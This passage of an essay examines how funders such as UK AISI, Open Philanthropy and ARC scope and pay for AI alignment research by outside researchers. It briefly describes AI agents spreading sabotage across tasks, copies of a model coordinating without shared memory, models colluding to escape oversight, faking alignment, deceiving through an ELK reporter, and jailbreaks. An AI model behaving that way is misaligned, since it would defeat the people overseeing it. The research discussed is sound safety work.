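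The organisers looked for applicants well outside the AI safety field. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, invited users of Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to a meeting in London in October 2025. He wanted more experts in complexity theory and other areas of theory to work on safety, including people who had never done so.

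UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. In February 2026 the institute announced funding for 60 of them. New backers had by then raised the total funding to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

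Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted applicant had four weeks with a "Research Sponsor" to develop the full application, and staff helped them explain more clearly how the project would make a difference. Much of the scoping therefore happened after researchers had applied, with the institute providing context for the methods they brought from their own fields. This is probably easier than writing a perfect problem for a stranger, but it takes a lot of specialists' time, and 41 of these collaborations ended without a grant.

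The response shows that many researchers will apply for alignment money when they can see a connection to their own work, regardless of Yudkowsky's experience with professors. The announcement gives no figure for how many applicants were new to the subject, and one of the three projects it highlights belongs to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio to build safer AI. The Project also accepted proposals on problems outside its lists, so some grants may have no direct link to a gap in a safety case.

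In 2021, Shlegeris could not think of an example of outsiders doing such work, and he blamed a shortage of well-scoped problems. He later joined the advisory board of the Project, one of the biggest efforts to supply such problems. In a statement published by UK AISI, he said he was excited for the Project to enable technical research on the risks of advanced AI. He did not mention outside researchers, so the statement does not retract his earlier view.

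### How two of the grants could affect a safety decision

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's choices. With colleagues, they are applying this work to AI systems. One part of their project models how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. Another part studies "memory design". Developers can make an AI system forget, which an employer can't do with an employee, and this may give them new ways to shape its behaviour.

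In the debate safety case, Buhl and colleagues relied on resetting the data centre after each task, because otherwise the agent could spread its sabotage over many tasks. An error rate of one in 1,000 allows 100 bad actions over 100 tasks of 1,000 actions each, and an agent able to plan across tasks could take ten of them in a single task. Bergemann and Morris might prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that forgets everything between tasks cannot gain from such a plan. Experimenters would then have to check whether real models meet those conditions. If they did, a company could adopt the reset rule, and a reviewer could count the theorem and the experiments as evidence when deciding whether to approve the agent for use.

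The experiments are probably the hardest part. Economic models usually give each player definite preferences, but a language model may have none that stay the same between conversations. Buhl and colleagues also pointed out that copies of one system might coordinate without sharing memory, since each could expect the others to reason as it does. A theorem about forgetting would have to account for this before it could support the safety case.

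Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Many settings of a model can do equally well in training, and developers struggle to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a method, Energy Conserving Descent, whose results follow a known probability distribution. The Stanford researchers will test it at a larger scale and study whether developers could use it to steer training towards aligned solutions, even when misaligned ones are simpler.

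Their work is relevant to the key claim about training, because Buhl and colleagues had little evidence that ordinary methods would reach the honest equilibrium. If a developer knew how likely each kind of solution was, it could estimate in its safety case the chance that training had produced a dishonest model. But it would still need a way to tell which solutions are honest, which the optimiser does not provide. Companies would also have to use the method for their largest models, and they are unlikely to do so if it is much slower than their current methods.

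The project is also testing whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. Success would remove that obstacle, but it would also help companies build more capable models, whether or not the method made them safer. The funder would learn more about the project's value from an early test of steering than from an early gain in speed.

### The missing second round

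When the institute announced the grants, it said applications for a second round would open in summer 2026, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeated this for a time. A later notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run other academic grant programmes.

A plausible explanation is that the people who ran the first round left. Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts left the alignment team to help found Resolution, a non-profit that hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would keep advising the institute. He did not mention the second round, and nobody involved has publicly linked it to the departures. The institute may equally have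 run short of money, or may want to see what the first 60 projects produce.

The founders of Resolution have also partly changed their approach. The 2025 agenda was to divide alignment into pieces that researchers in separate places could solve in parallel. Resolution now plans to do most of its research in-house, because its founders think science moves fastest when talented people share a building and talk regularly. They fear that groups that share ideas only every six months would do so too few times before superintelligence arrives. They still expect researchers in one field to set problems for those in another, and they may make grants to other groups later. Their choice suggests that they found the pieces harder to separate than the agenda had implied, or at least that waiting for separate groups had become too slow.

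Few results have appeared so far, so it is too early to judge the programme by its publications. A count of papers would also not show whether anyone had used one to support a safety case. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), an early paper from the programme, acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. It reports experiments on a training method that OpenAI has also studied, so it is hard to know how much of the work depended on the Project's money.

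### Funders with other motives

Most of the Project's backers are not longtermist organisations. They include government institutes in Britain, Canada and Australia, public research agencies, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* justifies the spending mainly by its near-term benefits, such as public trust in AI, faster medical scans and new jobs.

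The Project is therefore good evidence that researchers from many fields will work on alignment problems, but weaker evidence about what a longtermist funder would achieve by paying them. A government institute offers prestige, staff and computing power that a private foundation may not have. Its aims are also closer than a longtermist funder's to those of researchers who want AI to be safe in their own lifetimes. The Project did not test whether such researchers would keep working on a problem whose benefits would come mostly after their deaths.

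Where governments and companies already pay for such research, a longtermist funder can concentrate on what they leave out, including results that a company might not want to publish. More immediately, while the second round is delayed, it could fund some of the 41 shortlisted applicants who received no grant. Some of their proposals were presumably weak, but any that were rejected only because the money ran out would be worth considering. The applicants have already spent four weeks developing them with a specialist, so the new funder would not have to pay for most of the scoping.

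## How grants, prizes and benchmarks carry the funder's goal

The Alignment Project gave each shortlisted applicant four weeks with a specialist, which few private funders could match. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety grantmaking said in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that staff time was the main limit on the team's impact. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes the same shortage across the field, where dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but only a tiny number of advisers can find and check projects for them. When nobody has time to explain the goal in person, researchers have to learn it from the terms of the grant or prize.

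The main forms of payment differ in when the researcher learns what the funder wants, and in what the money buys.

| Form of payment | When the researcher learns the goal | What the funder pays for | Who bears the cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended support | In conversation, before the grant | A person's time and judgement | The funder |
| Request for proposals | From published topics and criteria, before applying | A planned project | Mostly the funder |
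| Prize for a stated result | From the rules, before starting work | A result that satisfies the judges | The entrants |
| Benchmark or contest | From the score, throughout the work | A better score, or a better test | Mostly the entrants |
| Joint programme with a public agency | From the agency's call | A project that passes the agency's review | Both funders |

### Open-ended support for a person

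A funder can back a person and let them choose and scope the problem. The best evidence on how scientists use such freedom comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two American funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity, appoints scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually pays for a project described in advance, reviews it sooner and is less forgiving of failure.

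HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, so simply comparing them with other scientists would overstate the effect of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group, and measured how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Each paper was therefore about 40% more likely to reach that top 1% (1.96 ÷ 1.39 = 1.41).

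HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier papers. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign of riskier research, although the number of these papers grew no faster than the scientists' total output. HHMI also offers generous funding and prestige, so freedom may not explain all the difference.

HHMI wanted good biology, and citations are a fair measure of that, but they are a much weaker measure of whether a result serves a longtermist funder's goal. Azoulay and colleagues also found that HHMI investigators moved into new topics, which is good for a funder who would welcome any discovery. If a longtermist funder gave an outside researcher the same freedom, the researcher might move to a topic unrelated to AI safety without breaking any promise.

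Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has nevertheless made some very large grants based on confidence in particular people. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Geoffrey Irving's new organisation, Resolution. Irving has worked on AI safety for years, so the funder has little need to explain the problem to him. It also approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved this grant 12 days after the first conversation.

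Yudkowsky's advisers had told him that money could not get mathematicians of this rank to work on problems that bored them. Tsimerman is better placed than most grantmakers to know which problems would interest them. But the funder is relying on him to explain its goal to others, so if he misunderstands it at the start, the mistake could spread through the whole institute.

Small, speculative grants to people can also succeed. Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. However, an early grant that a funder chooses to highlight is a poor guide to the average one, because such letters seldom mention the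 grants that failed.

### A request for proposals

Researchers learn much more from a request for proposals before they apply. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas. The funder starred eight areas that it was especially eager to support, including tests of whether AI systems could collude to escape human oversight and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned during training. It put a dagger on three for which it would set a high bar: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. The last two are also among the hardest to specify for someone who doesn't already know what the funder wants.

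Open Philanthropy said its list favoured areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to rank the most important problems. This limit is sensible because evaluators who don't understand a topic can't tell whether a proposal is relevant. But a researcher from an unfamiliar discipline may have the most to add in an area that nobody on the funder's staff can judge.

Open Philanthropy published a long guide that gave about a hundred example projects and set conditions for each research area. One area was "jailbreaks", which are inputs that make a model break its developers' rules. In much jailbreak research, a single forbidden answer counts as a success. Open Philanthropy instead wanted cases in which a model competently pursued a forbidden goal, because it expected simple mistakes to disappear as developers made models more capable. Researchers can meet this condition even if they don't share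 that expectation.

The guide also included a strict test for "unlearning", the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. An attacker gets full access to the model and a sample of the removed facts, then retrains it on the sample to see whether the other facts come back. If developers remove 1,000 facts and the attacker retrains the model on 800, a good method should leave it unable to answer questions about the other 200. Existing methods failed such tests badly.

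Applying took little effort. The first step was a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within two weeks. It encouraged people who had barely thought about the topics to apply. Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million, and a single project would usually last between six months and two years. Open Philanthropy bore most of the risk, because it paid for salaries and computing whether or not the research succeeded.

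Applicants may describe the work they already wanted to do in the funder's vocabulary, then return to their own priorities once they have the money. Strict conditions make it harder to relabel existing plans, but only later checks can catch a group that changes course after it is funded. The funder can also choose the wrong topics. One reader of the request complained that most of its areas were about testing or understanding AI systems, and few were about building systems that do what their developers intend.

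A request can also change a funder's whole portfolio. An outside analyst who reviewed Open Philanthropy's grants estimated that evaluations and benchmarks received two thirds of its technical safety funding in 2024, mostly because of an earlier request for benchmarks. After the 2025 request, total technical safety giving rose from $46 million to $157 million a year, spread over more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving credited the request with part of the increase. It also concluded that the main bottleneck was now money and talent rather than useful lines of research. In 2022, by contrast, Karnofsky thought well-scoped research was vanishingly rare.

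In the same letter, the chief executive warned against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who fit into the funder's vision. In its next call, *Project Tailwind* (2026), Coefficient Giving seeks founders of new AI safety organisations and offers a bounty for successful referrals. *Build something important* lists initiatives that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers want to fund, but founders can also propose their own.

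### Prizes for a stated result

With a prize, the funder pays only after seeing the work. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment, offered prizes for work on a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, the system may know that the diamond is gone while people watching still think it is there. ARC wanted a way to train a "reporter" to answer questions honestly from what the system knows. Training could instead produce a reporter that says what a person watching would believe, because both kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever people can check them.

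Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants suggested a training method and ARC looked for a situation in which it would fail. A method earned at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had already listed, even if ARC could break it with a new one. A sufficiently promising new idea could earn $50,000. Entrants could email an outline and ask whether they were on the right track.

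One popular idea was to reward reporters whose answers change when the hidden facts change. An honest reporter would answer differently before and after the theft, while one that repeats what people believe would not. But a dishonest reporter could also vary its answers by choosing at random among stories that fit the camera footage. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so it gave the best entries of this kind only an honourable mention.

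The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in its contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC was pleased by the number and quality of the entries, several of which contained ideas or counterexamples new to it. But most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and nobody won $50,000. ARC also admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

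An entry could win a prize without making much progress on the underlying problem. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. He estimated that they took him 20 to 30 hours, and said that he had come to understand the problem well but had not found a solution he was excited about. ARC partly wanted this, since a major purpose of the contest was to help people learn enough to contribute, but the contest worked much less well as a way of buying solutions.

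The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) next prize required much less background knowledge. *Prizes for matrix completion problems* (2023) offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two mathematical questions that had come up in ARC's research. One amounts to whether there is a fast way to tell, given only some of the correlations in a table, if the rest can be filled in consistently. For example, if A rises and falls closely with B, and B with C, then A and C cannot move strongly in opposite directions. ARC would accept either a fast method or a proof, under a standard assumption, that none exists.

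No one fully solved either problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave three partial prizes of $500 and concluded in *Matrix completion prize results* that the problems were hard. ARC had wanted a method whose running time grew only with the logarithm of the precision. With such a method, a millionfold increase in precision would multiply part of the work by about 20, compared with a million if the time grew in proportion to the precision. ARC guessed that only some form of the slower kind was possible. Angell (2024) later presented solutions of that kind in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*. The question was precise enough for a researcher to make progress on it after the contest closed.

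The two contests placed the risk of failure almost entirely on entrants. ARC paid only $1,500 for the matrix problems, however long people had worked on them. A prize is worth pursuing for money alone only if the prize multiplied by the chance of winning exceeds the cost of trying. A researcher who expects a 2% chance of success from a year's work worth $150,000 would need a $7.5 million prize to break even. A $5,000 prize will therefore mostly attract people who find the problem interesting, already have a likely method or can test an idea in a few evenings. This may also explain why so many InnoCentive winners adapted existing solutions.

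Interest in a prize can also fade. The Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* describes an earlier contest for alignment research whose four rounds attracted 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. The contest's problems included a lack of prestige and the time it took to run.

### A $1 billion prize

Karnofsky asked what alignment result would justify a prize large enough to overcome most of these obstacles. He suggested $1 billion, but said that figure was not special. The result would have to be fairly concrete. It would also have to show how hard alignment is, improve the chances of aligning very powerful AI, or at least lead many people to do more relevant research while pursuing it. He thought longtermist funders would be excited to pay for a well-designed prize.

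Besides the money, he worried that a prize that large would compete with other causes for attention and draw people away from their existing research, as it is meant to do. If the funder later realised it should have chosen another goal, the prize would already have diverted that attention and research. The funder would also need to guide entrants, judge their work and write rules that excluded spurious wins. He therefore wanted someone to compare the main approaches to alignment first.

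ARC's experience supports this caution. The ELK contest came closer to the kind of problem Karnofsky wanted solved, but ARC had to rely heavily on its own judgement, and many prizes went to ideas it could already break. With $1 billion at stake, such decisions would lead to constant disputes. The matrix questions were easier to judge, but answers to them would have been far less useful to a longtermist. Nobody has yet described an alignment result that is both as valuable as an ELK solution and as easy to check as a matrix proof. Until someone does, the money would probably do more good in smaller prizes and ordinary grants.

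### Benchmarks and contests

A benchmark gives researchers feedback while they work, and a contest adds money for the best results. The organisers usually define the problem when they choose what to measure. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which opened in 2022, left much of this to entrants, who had to find tasks on which larger language models did worse and build the tests. Larger models usually do better, and the organisers wanted exceptions because these might reveal harmful behaviour that ordinary training strengthens.

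The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000, including a top prize of $100,000. *Inverse Scaling* (Ian McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) reports that they gave 11 third prizes of $5,000 each and no larger ones. One winning task asked models to judge whether a bet had been wise. The examples in the prompt all described good bets that won or bad bets that lost, and larger models were more likely to judge a new bet by its outcome instead of its odds.

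Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tested the 11 tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing power. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), they reported that only four tasks still showed inverse scaling, while on six others performance fell and then recovered as models grew. The contest had found real failures, and its tests were easy for others to reuse. But a longtermist funder wants to know which failures will remain in much more capable systems, and a trend across 2022 models was weak evidence of that.

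The Alignment Research Center's latest contest starts with a narrower task. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) promised at least $100,000 in prizes for methods that predict a neural network's average behaviour from its internal weights. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and average the results, but this works badly for rare events. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Open Philanthropy's 2025 request had starred the problem of estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, so the two funders sought similar research by different means.

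AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* describes a contest in which each method gets a network's weights and a fixed computing budget, and is scored on the error in its estimates for the final layer. A researcher can improve that score without having any opinion about AI risk. But the contest uses networks with random weights because, according to AIcrowd, trained ones are very hard to analyse. A method could therefore win by exploiting features of random networks that trained ones lack.

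The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also foresaw that teams might climb the leaderboard without learning anything useful. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for the methods that most improved understanding. ARC was less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code optimised by language models, even if they scored well. In terms of the multitask model, ARC used its own judgement to reward the part of the work that the score could not measure.

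In Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest closer to the ELK problem, teams build lie detectors for language models. The organisers induce the models to lie, so they know which statements are false, whereas ARC had no such answer key for ELK. This makes the test less realistic, because a detector that recognises lies told on instruction may miss a model that deceives people without being instructed to.

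### Programmes with a public science agency

Some researchers who don't visit AI safety websites do read their national science agency's calls for proposals. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme run with Open Philanthropy and its main funder, Good Ventures. That November, the NSF announced the first awards, which totalled $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each.

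The call excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks. This condition addressed the overlap between safety and capabilities, and academics could apply it without sharing the funder's reasons. But the call covered "learning-enabled systems", which include self-driving cars and drones as well as language models. A project that stops drones from crashing may meet every condition in the call and do little about the risks that most worry a longtermist.

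In a joint programme, the private funder can influence the call but has less control over the awards. NSF reviewers judge proposals on their intellectual merit and broader impacts, and most know their own discipline better than the partner's theory of AI risk. In return, the partner gets experienced reviewers, shares the cost and reaches researchers whose universities already value NSF grants. UK AISI also combined public and private money in the Alignment Project, but involved its own specialists in the selection.

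### Choosing a form of payment

The choice depends mainly on how precisely the funder can describe the problem. When it can describe only a worry, it should support a person whose judgement it trusts. That person will usually share the funder's goal, so open-ended support is poorly suited to researchers with other aims. When the funder knows which questions matter but not how to answer them, a request for proposals with strict conditions is better, provided someone checks the work later. A public agency is a good partner when those conditions would make sense to reviewers who had never met the funder.

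Prizes suit problems with answers that an expert can check quickly. If the work is likely to take months, the funder should also pay some researchers for their time, or only people who can afford to go unpaid will enter. Benchmarks suit problems on which many small improvements would be useful. The funder should award some of the money by judgement rather than by score, as ARC did, and change the test once a higher score no longer means progress on the real problem.

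ARC and Coefficient Giving have moved in opposite directions. ARC went from a broad question about honest AI to two mathematical problems and then to a numerical score, and entrants needed to understand less of its thinking at each step. Coefficient Giving has added a search for founders to its published list of research topics. Almost any able researcher can take part in ARC's approach, but it covers only the parts of alignment that someone has made precise. Coefficient Giving can fund work on the rest, but only through founders who understand the goal well enough to define the problems themselves.

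## Choosing and checking grantees who have other aims

Applicants know more about their plans than the funder does, whatever form of payment it picks. A professor knows whether a proposal on "AI oversight" describes a new project or one the laboratory would have run anyway, while the funder has only the proposal. Safety funding also gives researchers a reason to describe existing work as safety research.

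This can lead to adverse selection, in which an offer attracts many people whom the funder would turn away if it knew what they knew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers apply. Twenty have plans that would serve the funder's goal, and 80 have plans for other work, relabelled to fit that goal. If reviewers accept 80% of the useful plans and 20% of the relabelled ones, they fund 16 of each. If a bigger budget then attracts another 80 relabelled plans, the same reviewers fund 16 useful projects and 32 relabelled ones. The useful share of their grants falls from a half to a third, even though they judge plans as accurately as before.

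Adverse selection can also happen between funders. Applicants whose project several funders have rejected for good reasons may keep applying until they reach a funder that doesn't know those reasons. Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, has published examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking. But a rejection can also be weak evidence of a project's quality. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session that Zhang hosted, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy warned against assuming that a project was poor value because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it, since many grantmakers there were extremely short of time. A new funder should therefore ask earlier funders for their reasons. This helps less with outside researchers, because most have never applied to a safety funder.

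### Overstated relevance

The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety pays for students to work on preventing an AI catastrophe. Applicants need a place on a PhD programme and a supervisor who will confirm support for that work. In an online discussion about funding new approaches to alignment, one critic called the condition reasonable, even necessary, but thought it rewarded academics for dishonesty that brought in money for projects or students. The critic knew a little about roughly a dozen professors on a related list and guessed that one or two would gladly support a student who was really exploring.

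Another participant was slightly more hopeful and would have recommended three or four of the professors, if they agreed at the start that the student could publish little or nothing. This participant thought most of the other professors had written nothing to suggest they knew what the core problems were.

Both participants were strict about what counts as a core problem, and neither showed that any professor had misled a funder. A supervisor may sincerely believe that making image classifiers more reliable will help prevent a catastrophe. Sincere exaggeration is probably harder to detect than lying, because the applicant will defend it with conviction and may have good evidence for everything except the claim that the work will help prevent a catastrophe.

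The critic also objected that applicants had to give a technical specification of their research, although the aim was to find ideas that nobody could specify yet. This requirement may favour the wrong applicants, because a routine project is easier to specify than a new idea. Someone else defended PhDs because they offer three to five years of unusual independence, particularly when the student's funding is guaranteed. Guaranteed funding protects students from pressure to work on a supervisor's topics, but the funder still has to judge how they will use their freedom.

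### Testing beliefs or testing work

Requiring applicants to share the funder's concern for the long-run future would not reliably prevent exaggeration, because a funder can't observe beliefs any better than it can observe plans. Suppose the applicants are a longtermist, a sceptic who admits to being one, and a sceptic who is willing to pretend. A test of belief admits the longtermist and the pretender. Among people with other aims, it therefore favours those willing to lie about their beliefs, who are also likely to overstate the relevance of their work.

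The test would also exclude many able people. Muehlhauser estimated that a few thousand people are primarily longtermists, so nearly all of the academics in Leech's estimate would fail if they answered honestly. Those who passed would tend to share assumptions, making it less likely that anyone would notice a mistaken one.

Shared aims matter for open-ended support, since nothing else ties the work to the funder's goal. Even then, past conduct is better evidence than a statement of belief. A researcher who once dropped a publishable project because it no longer answered the original question has shown that they will put the question ahead of publishing. For most other grants, the funder can test the work without assessing the applicant's philosophy.

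### Checks on the work

The easiest check is to ask applicants how their result would reach someone who could use it. Suppose a psychologist wants to study whether people notice when an AI-written summary leaves out an important fact. The psychologist might say that a company uses such summaries to decide whether a model is safe to release, and that the experiment will measure how often reviewers miss an omission. If the rate were high, the company would give reviewers the original documents. The funder can ask whether any company works this way and what it would do if the rate were low. Someone who has relabelled an old project can usually explain why the topic is important, but often has trouble saying who would act differently because of the result.

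Outside researchers may also struggle with this part of the application because they don't know how AI companies work, so specialists at the Alignment Project helped shortlisted applicants with it. Any applicant can now get a convincing account from a language model, so a conversation is a better test than another written page.

Past work is good evidence of ability and of whether someone finishes what they start. It is weaker evidence of relevance if the applicant has never worked on safety. A funder can learn a little more from it by comparing what the applicant promised earlier funders with what they published. If three grants on different subjects all led to papers on the same favourite method, a fourth probably will too.

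In the 2021 exchange with Aird, Shlegeris said he was very enthusiastic about funding people who had someone willing to mentor them and to be held somewhat accountable for whether they did anything useful. He estimated that he could make such a grant in about two hours: half an hour with the applicant, half an hour with the mentor and an hour of overhead. With four-month grants, five hours a week would cover all the grantmaking for 40 people.

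Mentors put in most of the hours. Shlegeris suggested that they spend an hour or two a week on projects they found interesting themselves. For 40 grantees over 17 weeks, that is 680 to 1,360 hours, compared with 80 for the grantmaker. He was thinking mainly of junior researchers, and an established professor might need only an occasional conversation with a safety specialist. But the specialist would still have to know the project well enough to notice drift, and have some reason to speak up about it. Shlegeris wanted organisations to judge mentors partly by what their researchers produced, because otherwise mentors might not really try.

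Staged payment limits the loss when the other checks fail. Suppose a funder gives ten researchers $200,000 each and only five of the projects turn out to be useful, so each useful project costs $400,000. If the funder instead pays each researcher $40,000 at first and reviews the projects after four months, it can stop funding those that don't look useful. Suppose the review keeps four of the five useful projects and one of the five others, and the funder pays the remaining $160,000 to each. The total cost is then $1.2 million for four useful projects, or $300,000 each. The saving would be smaller after paying the reviewers, and the funder would have ended one useful project.

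Short stages suit universities poorly because a professor may need several years of guaranteed money to take on a student. They also discourage exploratory work like the kind HHMI supports, which may have no results after four months. And the funder has to decide on time. Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 waited about two months on average for an answer, which would be a long gap between the first payment and the second.

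Reviewers can apply any of these checks if the funder matches each reviewer to a question they can answer. A complexity theorist can judge whether a proof is likely to work, but it takes a safety specialist to say whether anyone needs it. Few people can do both, so if the funder asks one reviewer for a single overall score, it can't tell which question the reviewer was able to answer.

### Who makes the decisions

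One critic of AI safety funders had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, and later led an AI policy group that several of those funders declined to fund. In 2025 he looked up the AI safety grantmaking staff of five large institutional funders. He found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation, and thought the funders' decisions were too informal as a result. He wanted funders to publish their criteria, score applications on each one, and explain in writing any decision to overrule the total score. He argued that malaria funders can learn from malaria rates, but AI grantmakers get too little feedback to discover good methods by trial and error.

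The critic had an obvious interest in the matter and was writing more about policy work than research. One grantmaker he spoke to replied that groups might chase the targets, for example by holding hundreds of worthless meetings with congressional staff. Another had come to think that cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate correctly that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guess. A third wrongly said that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria; the critic could point to several foundations that published theirs. The Long-Term Future Fund did score applications from −5 to +5, but he objected that this only turned a personal judgement into a number.

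Awarding points works well for homeless shelters because an inspector can count the beds. In research, a funder can count papers but not their relevance, and awarding points for papers would strengthen the incentive to publish that the funder is trying to counteract. Written criteria are still valuable, especially for outside researchers such as a historian in another country, who must rely on the funder's website because they can't learn informally what grantmakers like, as someone in the same office could.

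Experience at a traditional foundation would probably help a grantmaker set clear criteria and reply promptly, but it would not help them judge whether a theorem is useful. Zhang argued that the chair of a fund that mostly supports alignment research needs deep technical knowledge of the field, though not the ability of its best scientists. Otherwise, in Zhang's view, mediocre scientists or people with no technical background would end up setting the research agenda. Zhang admitted to not having enough of this knowledge to be an ideal chair.

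An earlier critic of the same fund had complained instead that people without a research record in a field can't assess the methods of a project in it. The fund's chair at the time replied that the team would consult outside experts when it lacked the knowledge. The critic thought this could work if the team was good at choosing reviewers, as journal editors are, and suggested asking reviewers narrow questions about method to reduce the effect of any prejudice against the topic. This is a sensible way to fund outside researchers, because no permanent staff could cover economics, psychology and complexity theory. The funder's staff could then concentrate on judging relevance.

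### How well anyone can judge a safety proposal

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They also measured how often the researchers agreed with one another.

The study started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for an Anthropic fellowship. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have motivated them and wrote new proposals in reply. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then judged 135 of these, with four assigned to each question. They scored the proposals alone from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs, and scored again.

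Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. This left 92 pairs. Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on a test of this size, so Fable 5 was barely better than chance, and the other models were not clearly better than chance.

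The results before filtering are at least as important for a funder. When the researchers first scored the proposals alone, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% when they had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident. When their confidence was medium or weak, agreement stayed close to chance even after discussion.

Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in another 9% someone did not know about relevant earlier work. A second reader can easily correct such errors. But more careful reading will not settle the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations about matters such as how future AI systems will behave, or the 21% that came from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success.

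A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements while the models could not. One of its creators agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. A funder that spends several hours on each application might do better than 77%, although nobody has tested this.

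The experiment also measured agreement among specialists, who can all be wrong. Its proposals came from a model and covered familiar areas of safety research. It therefore did not test how specialists would judge an applicant who was exaggerating, or an economist with an unfamiliar method, about whom they might well agree less.

It would be risky for funders with thousands of applications to let a model do the first round of screening. The models in the experiment gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. A model that screened applications against a request for proposals might similarly favour those that repeated the request's wording, which is what someone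 relabelling old work would do.

Models are much better at designing research than at choosing which problem to study. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and human experts eight fixed problems in AI research and compared how efficiently they chose experiments. The best model, Opus 5.5, could match the best human attempts with less than half the computing power. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.

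A funder can use AI models to look for flaws in an applicant's method, or for earlier work that the reviewers have missed, and leave people to judge whether the proposal is relevant to long-run AI safety. At least two specialists should score each proposal separately and then discuss it. If they still disagree about a group of middling proposals, the funder could choose among them by lottery. It would probably lose little by doing so, and unfamiliar ideas would get a chance that a committee might not give them.

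### Telling grantees the reasons

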